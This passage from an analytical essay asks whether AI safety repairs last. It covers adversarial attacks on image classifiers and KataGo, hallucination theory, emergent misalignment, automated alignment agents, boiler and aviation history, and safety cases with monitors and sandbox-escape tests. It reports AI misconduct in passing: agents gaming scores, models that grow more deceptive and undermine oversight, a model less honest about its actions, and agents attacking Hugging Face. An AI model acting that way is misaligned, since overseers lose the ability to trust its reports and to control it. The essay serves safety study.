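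Zhang's group built a defence that filters a picture before it reaches the network. Ordinary noise filters do this badly because the effect of any adversarial noise they leave can grow from layer to layer. The group therefore trained its filter to make the network's internal responses to the cleaned picture match its responses to the original, unattacked picture. The filter coped well with the attacks in a 2017 defence contest, which it won.

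A defence can also look strong because it disrupts the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness. Suppose a program rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and the formula gives no direction. But harmful pictures still exist, and an attacker can look for them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed they worked even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the gradient, and the paper gives ways around each of the three types of disruption it found.

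Researchers then began checking new defences for five warning signs of a disrupted gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the check and still have a disrupted gradient.

The usual standard for testing a defence is now an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to beat that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen recently published defences, although their inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that designing such attacks can't be automated. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails.

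Training networks on attacked pictures has lasted better as a defence. But the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison still misclassified about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and such scores cover only changes of a set type and size. Theory explains why robustness is hard to achieve in some simple settings, but it has not predicted which practical defences would survive.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

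Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in image recognition, because the best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and a program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of it. This attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the weights.

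The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search (that is, without looking ahead), and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This prevented the trick and hardly changed KataGo's strength.

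The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker won 95.7 per cent of games even when the repaired program searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make the program much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72 per cent of games against the unrepaired program searching 10 million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat this attacker, and human experts have learned to use its strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

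KataGo's developer began adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after they trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence, it won 92 per cent of games with only a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker found a new way to make KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the newer attacks, but another ring attack beat the May version more than half the time.

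For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old design was causing the problem. The right-hand column below is for programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to an attacker trained against the repaired program |
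|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples | 0% against the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% against the original | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little compute compared with finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might produce a fully robust program.

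Human players find the different ring attacks similar and equally easy to avoid. The program learned to handle the versions it had seen without learning the general rule, so these experiments support step three particularly well. They also show that a high average level of skill does not guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. Nobody has a theory that explains the weakness. The transformer experiment makes the network's design a less likely cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect that a program learns too little variety by playing only against itself. But they gave the attackers a fixed target and plenty of time to practise, and an attack would be harder if the developer kept updating the program.

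Large language models also fail when people choose inputs to defeat their safeguards, as Tseng and colleagues note.

### Why models give false answers

The song lyrics that ChatGPT invented for Zhang are a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

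Their theory starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It shows that a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if the researchers count a statement as "accepted" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let c be the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and g the share of errors in the text it writes. Then

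$$g\ \ge\ 2c-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often accepted statements occur in the training text with how often the model writes them. It is zero if the two match.

The proof covers the two ways the model can get a test item wrong. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is zero, then rejected statements must also make up a tenth of its own output. Each rejected statement has a very low probability, and there are far fewer true statements than errors, so true statements can account for only a little of that tenth, and the rest must be errors. The formula has a factor of 2 because each type of statement makes up half the test.

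Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V|/|E| is small. If a model misjudges 10 per cent of the test and δ is 1 per cent, more than 18 per cent of the birthdays it writes will be wrong. Training tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

The number of statements a model misjudges depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday unless the training text states it. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear just once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

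This result relies on an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next item will be new. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is 1.5 percentage points with 100 million examples, but with 10,000 it is 90 points and the bound is useless.

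Models don't have to answer every question, though. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false answers, but Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive this later training because most tests reward guessing. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 instead of 60, while giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

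They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by guessing, so it does better to say "I don't know". Under the usual scoring, the same guess would average 0.8 points.

The theorem is better supported than this explanation of why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises test scores, but do not test whether models hallucinate less when the scoring changes. Three of the four work for OpenAI, which could penalise guessing in its own training regardless of what public benchmarks reward. The theory also gives all errors equal weight, so a wrong birthday counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

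*Innovation* (2026) points out another limitation in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which defines a fact as anything that could appear in the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacked. The 2025 paper allows a more natural definition, in which hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real text contains mistakes, which can raise the error rate above what the theorem suggests.

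How often current models give false answers depends on how many of the questions concern rare facts and how often the model declines to answer, so no single figure describes the rate. Some types of error have become much less common. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells out the word and reliably finds one D. Searching the web also reduces hallucinations, but a model that finds nothing useful still scores better on tests by guessing.

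Theory explains this failure better than either of the others. But if Kalai and colleagues are right about the scoring, a better theory won't end it unless people also change the benchmarks. This weakens the strongest version of the persistence argument, which is that safety problems will end only when the theory matures.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

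Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, call this surprising because people see writing insecure code and being generally evil as quite different. (This is Miles Wang of OpenAI, not Tony Wang, who led the first Go study.) They reproduced the effect with code and found it in other fields too. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Then they asked the models 44 questions, such as what each would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

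Training on bad advice in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on good advice did not. When a model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also found misalignment when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it examples.

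More realistic training had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or if training had made it somewhat incoherent. A few bad examples are therefore unlikely to make a developer's model broadly misaligned, but training can still change behaviour that nobody is testing.

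To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after the harmful training. Using a sparse autoencoder, the feature-finding tool discussed earlier, they narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten with the strongest effect. One of these corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. These changes in behaviour are better evidence of the feature's role than a plausible label. The likely explanation is that the original model had already learned from its training text how unpleasant characters talk, and that training on bad advice made it act more like one.

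Later research supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models whose weights are public. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had been behaving well by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

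The repair was surprisingly easy. Wang and colleagues found that training on another 200 examples, all harmless, after the insecure-code training suppressed all the misalignment they could measure. Even examples unrelated to good conduct could reverse it. Developers could also use the toxic-persona feature as an early warning, because it sometimes revealed the problem before the test questions did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict some of the differences in its alignment scores afterwards. Researchers have begun to predict a failure that surprised them in 2025, but only now that they know what to look for.

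Emergent misalignment supports the first part of the persistence argument, since training caused behaviour nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that repairs don't last, because researchers created the new condition on purpose and the repair worked on the questions they asked. They would need to test the repaired models in quite different situations, and after further training, to know how broadly the repair holds.

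### Faults that training removed

Many faults of older systems are now rare. In the 1980s and 1990s, language models typically predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot reliably choose "her mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "his mind" after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both phrases end in the same two words. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. Models that read the whole sentence can get both right. Image recognition has improved too. Zhang and colleagues report that the error rate on a standard set of pictures was as high as 50 per cent in 2011, and that Microsoft's network did better than people four years later.

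Better training can also reduce failures more closely related to safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to repair ten such failures, including deception, hallucination, power seeking, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, with a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley.

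For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one processor. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or to use questions from the tests. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed:

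$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

Raising a score from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closes half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each failure. The program combined the results using their geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

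The best methods reduced all ten failures. They improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The repaired models also did better in almost every comparison when another AI system designed conversations to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. How widely a repair works therefore depends partly on the variety of tests developers use to make it, as the Go experiments also suggest.

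Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows that agents can easily try many ideas, which matters if new failures keep appearing, but not that their ideas are better than people's.

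In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

These results are good evidence that repairs do more than memorise known cases. But the agents reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two comparison runs that targeted the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that repairing one failure can make another worse.

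The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, which people can already measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a remaining problem, because agents need a test to improve against. Some harmful behaviour may also appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Automation could therefore make repairs much faster, but people would still have to notice a failure first.

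The repairing agents can also misbehave. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious concern about research that is hard to check. Even agents that are not trying to deceive anyone may make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers may wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using tests with measurable results, but many safety questions don't have such tests.

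### How to count repairs fairly

Whether repairs seem to last depends on which failures are counted. Repairs to image defences and Go programs seldom seem to last, while repairs to grammar and spelling nearly always do. Publications are a poor sample because a broken defence or a strange new failure makes a more interesting paper than a fault that stayed fixed. A fair count would start with a list of failures drawn up before anyone knew which repairs would last.

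Anyone counting these failures would also have to decide when two of them are the same. Most of KataGo's repairs worked if each ring attack in Go counts as a new failure, though new failures kept appearing, but the repairs did not work if all ring attacks count as one failure. Both counts are valid, but the second is more useful for judging whether the program can recognize the danger. Whoever does the counting should choose a rule in advance and apply it to successful repairs as well.

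Each repair needs a new test, preferably run by people who did not make the repair and are trying to defeat it. They should repeat the test after later updates and record how much effort they put in.

The count should account for how much people use the system and how severe the failures are. Suppose developers repair 100 failures, and a year later 10 have returned and 300 new ones have appeared. If people now use the system ten times as much and in ten times as many kinds of situation, failures per kind of situation have fallen by more than two thirds, even though the total has risen from 100 to 310.

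Finally, counting only the failures that people have found would make a poorly tested system look safe. A method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake can help estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams independently search the same system. The first finds 40 failures and the second finds 50, including 20 that the first also found. The second team found half of the failures the first team found, so it probably found about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 70, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

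## Safety engineering without a complete theory

Engineers rarely know how many undiscovered faults a machine has, but they have often made machines acceptably safe before anyone fully understood how they worked. This is the most serious objection to the persistence argument, because if people did this with boilers and aeroplanes, they may do it with AI too. The objection casts doubt on the stronger conclusions, that failures will keep appearing and that only theory can end them. It doesn't affect the weakest conclusion, that no guarantee is available, because a good accident record doesn't prove that a machine is safe.

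### Exploding boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at a low pressure of 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers exploded. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, told this story as a warning to programmers, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted it for safety engineers.

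Steamboats had some of the worst accidents. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 of them exploded between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people and injuring 2,097. That is about seven explosions a year, with an average of eleven deaths in each.

Engineers responded with two safety devices. A valve released steam when the pressure became dangerous, and a lead plug was supposed to melt when the boiler became too hot. The number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers did not understand how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so they had designed the devices partly by guesswork. They had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but most had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices.

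The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then studied boiler explosions for six years, using the US government's first research grant for technology. Its experiments disproved popular theories about why boilers exploded. It published guidelines for building safer boilers and asked Congress to regulate them. Congress at first only made negligent owners compensate the families of the dead, which did not reduce explosions. In 1852, after more disasters, it passed a stricter law that reduced steamboat accidents. The law did not cover factory or locomotive boilers, which continued to explode.

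According to Leveson, nobody properly understood how steam forms in a boiler until well after 1850. The 1852 law therefore worked before the theory was complete, although it came after the research.

Britain enforced high standards more widely in the late nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate was roughly fourteen times as high. American engineers could read the same science as British ones, so standards and inspection probably explain much of the difference. Americans may also have used more boilers per person. This is good evidence against the claim that only theory can end safety problems.

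But the history also partly supports Zhang. Safety devices that engineers designed without understanding boilers failed for decades, and Leveson concludes that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation than low-pressure ones. The kind of science also mattered, because engineers quickly learned enough about how steam acts in a cylinder to build more powerful engines while they still knew little about why boilers burst. AI developers are in a similar position. They can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but not what harm it might do.

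### Safer flying

Aviation has a better record, although its early aircraft were also dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that accidents and attacks killed one airline passenger worldwide for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, halving roughly every nine years.

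Aviation accidents fell steadily because investigators found their causes, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then changed designs, training and procedures. No breakthrough in the theory of flight explains such a steady fall.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how this works and why theory alone was not enough. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split because repeated stress had made cracks grow in the metal. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, and the manufacturer had tested for it. But the manufacturer had earlier exposed its test cabin to unusually high pressure, which inadvertently made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the results did not apply to the aircraft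 it sold.

Boiler makers began with little relevant theory and few rules. Aircraft makers had both, but still had to learn from accidents what they had missed. Failures may therefore keep appearing for a long time, as the persistence argument holds, but in aviation they became rare enough for most people to accept.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued about this history in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he complained that machine learning had "become alchemy".

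Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. He said alchemy had worked in some ways, since alchemists found ways to make medicines, dye cloth and improve glass, but they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. He did not mind alchemy in photo-sharing software, but machine learning was beginning to affect health care and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on knowledge that people could check. As one example, he cited an email from an engineer whose model had stopped working after another team changed how some underlying software rounded numbers. Nobody had expected such a small change to matter, but the model's error rate rose from under 25 per cent to almost 100.

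Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that he fundamentally disagreed. Engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought it was natural for practice to come before theory, and dangerous to criticise a whole field for it. He said researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years because the theory was weak, even though the networks worked.

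LeCun was right that the inventions came before the theory, but his examples show that a machine can be useful before people understand it, not that it can be safe. High-pressure engines were extremely useful in the same decades that they killed thousands of people. Simon and colleagues use two of the same examples to argue for more theory, because aerodynamics later helped engineers build better aircraft.

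Rahimi wanted more simple experiments and simple theorems that would help explain larger systems. He was not asking anyone to stop work until a full theory arrived. His request is much closer to what the Franklin Institute did for boilers than to the complete predictive theory in the persistence argument, and it is more reasonable than asking for such a theory.

### When people can learn from failure

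Leveson describes how engineers learn by trial and error. They look for the cause of an accident, correct it, and eventually write the correction into standards and laws. She calls this a very slow way to gain knowledge. Judging by boilers and aeroplanes, trial and error works when people survive the failures and report them, investigators can find the causes, designs stay the same long enough for the lessons to apply, and engineers can add a safety margin for what they still don't know.

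In 2026, OpenAI had a small success in learning from failure, according to its own account in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some of its staff were trying out a model trained for long tasks when it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, improved its training, and began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions. It also gave users more control before restoring limited access.

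Most AI failures so far have been survivable in the sense that a steamboat explosion was, since everyone who was not on the boat could learn from it. An AI system that escaped human control for good would not leave people that chance, and one that helped someone release a deadly virus might not either. AI failures are also less isolated. A cracked boiler endangers one boat, but millions of people may use the same model on the same day, all exposed to any fault in it.

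Steamboat boiler explosions were hard to hide, so reporting them was never the main difficulty. A failed AI task can look normal, as many did in Li and colleagues' tests, and usually only the developer and the customer have the records. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but common rules for reporting incidents were still missing that September, when OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for them. The law requires airlines to report serious incidents, even when doing so embarrasses them.

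AI investigators can test for causes in ways that aviation investigators cannot. They can restart an AI agent from the moment before it misbehaved and run it a thousand times. They can also train a small model with and without suspicious data, which is roughly how Wang and colleagues traced broad misbehaviour to training on bad advice. But finding the data responsible does not necessarily explain the mechanism, and repeating the training of a very large model is expensive. For a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), an investigator may know exactly what an agent did and still be unsure what in its training led it to do so.

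AI compares worst on *stability*. An airliner stays in production for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of later flights. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September 2026, and before the end of the month OpenAI had decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, according to which the newer model was less honest about which actions it had taken. Had GPT-6.1 been released, what users had learned about the old model's honesty in those few weeks could have misled them about the new one.

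OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. That precaution applies equally to current and future models because it concerns the computers around the model. People who study AI failures will probably learn more durable lessons about permissions, backups and supervision than about the behavior of a particular network.

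A boiler maker can add a *margin* of safety by using thicker metal. If the boiler would burst at 500 pounds per square inch and runs at 100, it can be weaker than its maker thinks and still hold. Nobody knows how to build a similar margin into a language model's honesty, so developers surround the model with several protections. If one fails, another may work. OpenAI has four layers of protection, which include sandboxes, monitors and training in good behaviour.

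How much margin the layers provide depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss the same action only once in 10,000. Now suppose that one dangerous action in a hundred exploits a weakness that all the layers share. The chance that an action gets past all four is then

$$0.01+0.99\times 0.1^4\approx 0.0101$$

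This is about a hundred times higher, and adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. A more capable model may be better at finding such weaknesses, so this margin, unlike the margin from thick metal, can shrink without anyone changing the protections.

### Safety outside the model

If the lessons about a model's surroundings last longer, it makes sense to put more of the protection there. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that safety work should have focused on those surroundings from the start. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The experts concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This did not surprise Dobbe, because he thinks nobody can establish safety by examining a model alone.

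Dobbe's approach, called *system safety*, comes largely from Leveson. It starts from the harms that people want to prevent in a particular place, such as a hospital ward. Designers work out which situations could lead to those harms, then set requirements for everything involved, including the software, the staff, their instructions and the managers who set their workload. The last step is to ask what the model has to do. Dobbe complains that the International AI Safety Report defines a system as models plus parts such as interfaces and filters, which leaves out the user. When the system includes people, designers can also consider training the staff, changing the procedure or banning a use.

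Leveson's essay describes an airline with an excellent maintenance record that gave its mechanics a program to advise them on repairs. Maintenance quality fell because the mechanics began to depend on the program and stopped taking responsibility for decisions. Quality rose again after the airline changed the program to give only information, and only when a mechanic asked for it. Tests of the program's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from how the mechanics used the advice.

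Dobbe is especially critical of general-purpose models. Software lacks the physical limits that steel imposes on a bridge designer, so programmers keep adding functions and then patches for the problems these cause. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. General-purpose models are the extreme case, since their developers cannot know the settings in which people will use them. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that people in dangerous settings should often use something simpler.

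Leveson gave similar advice about nuclear power stations in 1992. A Canadian utility had used about 6,000 lines of simple code for an emergency shutdown system, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly, with hardware to catch some software errors. A planned British system had 100,000 lines and would both run the reactor and shut it down. She considered combining these functions a mistake because a single fault might then affect both.

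Dobbe's argument is convincing for most ordinary uses, such as the earlier examples of the deleted records and the draft replies. But the contradiction is less clear than he suggests, because a company can build a safe system for one narrow purpose around a model that could do many other things.

System safety works less well for very capable agents. Designers need to list what each part of the system might do, which is feasible for a valve but not for an agent that can write and run its own programs. An agent can also interfere with the rest of the system, for example by persuading an operator to ignore an alarm or by finding a gap in the barriers that contain it. OpenAI's agents did something like the latter when they attacked Hugging Face. System safety therefore reduces how much people need to predict about a model, but it helps less as the model gets better at defeating the other protections.

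### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether the whole arrangement is good enough. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify such decisions, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case begins with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. The manager's main claim might be that her agent will not destroy any record the company must keep.

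| Supporting claim | Evidence | What she must predict about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only a copy of the database | Access settings, and testers who tried to reach the original | It will not find a route that the testers missed |
| A clerk rejects harmful changes before anyone applies them to the original | A trial in which the clerk looked for planted errors | Its errors will be about as easy to notice as the planted ones |
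| Staff can restore lost records for 30 days | Regular practice at restoring them | Nothing, provided it cannot reach the backups |

This is better than a list of test scores because anyone who disagrees can point to the claim they doubt. It also shows the manager where to spend money, including on good backups, which don't require a theory of the agent.

However, a safety case can be badly prepared. In 2006, a British Nimrod military reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for 30 years.

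*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI companies could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

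OpenAI's guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training") that training must pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, then has a veto. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it must investigate the causes and publish its findings.

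The dissenting report is a sensible protection against the assumption that misled the Nimrod's engineers. But its author and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which loses money when training stops. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI really carried it out. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The September guidelines also had a large gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that they applied only to reinforcement learning, and not to use of the finished model by OpenAI's own staff or anyone else.

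### Where the case still needs a prediction

Monitoring is one place where a safety case depends on knowledge that developers don't have. OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all misaligned actions of the kinds it already knows about. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of those, but one misaligned action in ten is of an unknown kind, and the monitor catches only 20 per cent of these. It then catches

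$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.2=0.911$$

of all misaligned actions, and misses nearly 9 per cent instead of 1. OpenAI can measure the 99 per cent. It can only guess the other two figures, because it has no examples of unknown kinds to count or to test the monitor on.

Containment raises a similar difficulty, since the safety case for a training run has to be written before the model exists. OpenAI has teams of its strongest existing models try to escape from its sandboxes and reach the internet. If they fail, the company still has to predict that the new model will not be much better at escaping. Under the guidelines, it repeats the test with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, so each prediction has to hold only until the next checkpoint. Forecasting a few days of training requires much less than a general theory, and past runs give some evidence of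 how fast such skills grow. The forecast could still be wrong if a skill appeared suddenly.

Developers have to predict far more once people begin to use the model. OpenAI says that it relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour. But customers want an agent that can read their email and change their files, and as a model gains such access, the safety case depends more on how the model behaves. Long experience could help developers predict that behaviour, as it has for airliners. Because of the statistical limits of testing, however, they would need far more experience than they can gather before they replace the model.

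OpenAI's leaders have since suggested tying safety cases to capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed threshold. They would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the model's loss in nats.

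This choice would let a company know in advance roughly when it would reach a threshold, because scaling laws forecast the loss well. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity, like the loss, is also an average that can hide dangerous skills. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. A company could then accurately forecast when it would need a new safety case, but not whether it could write one.

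## Proved guarantees and their limits

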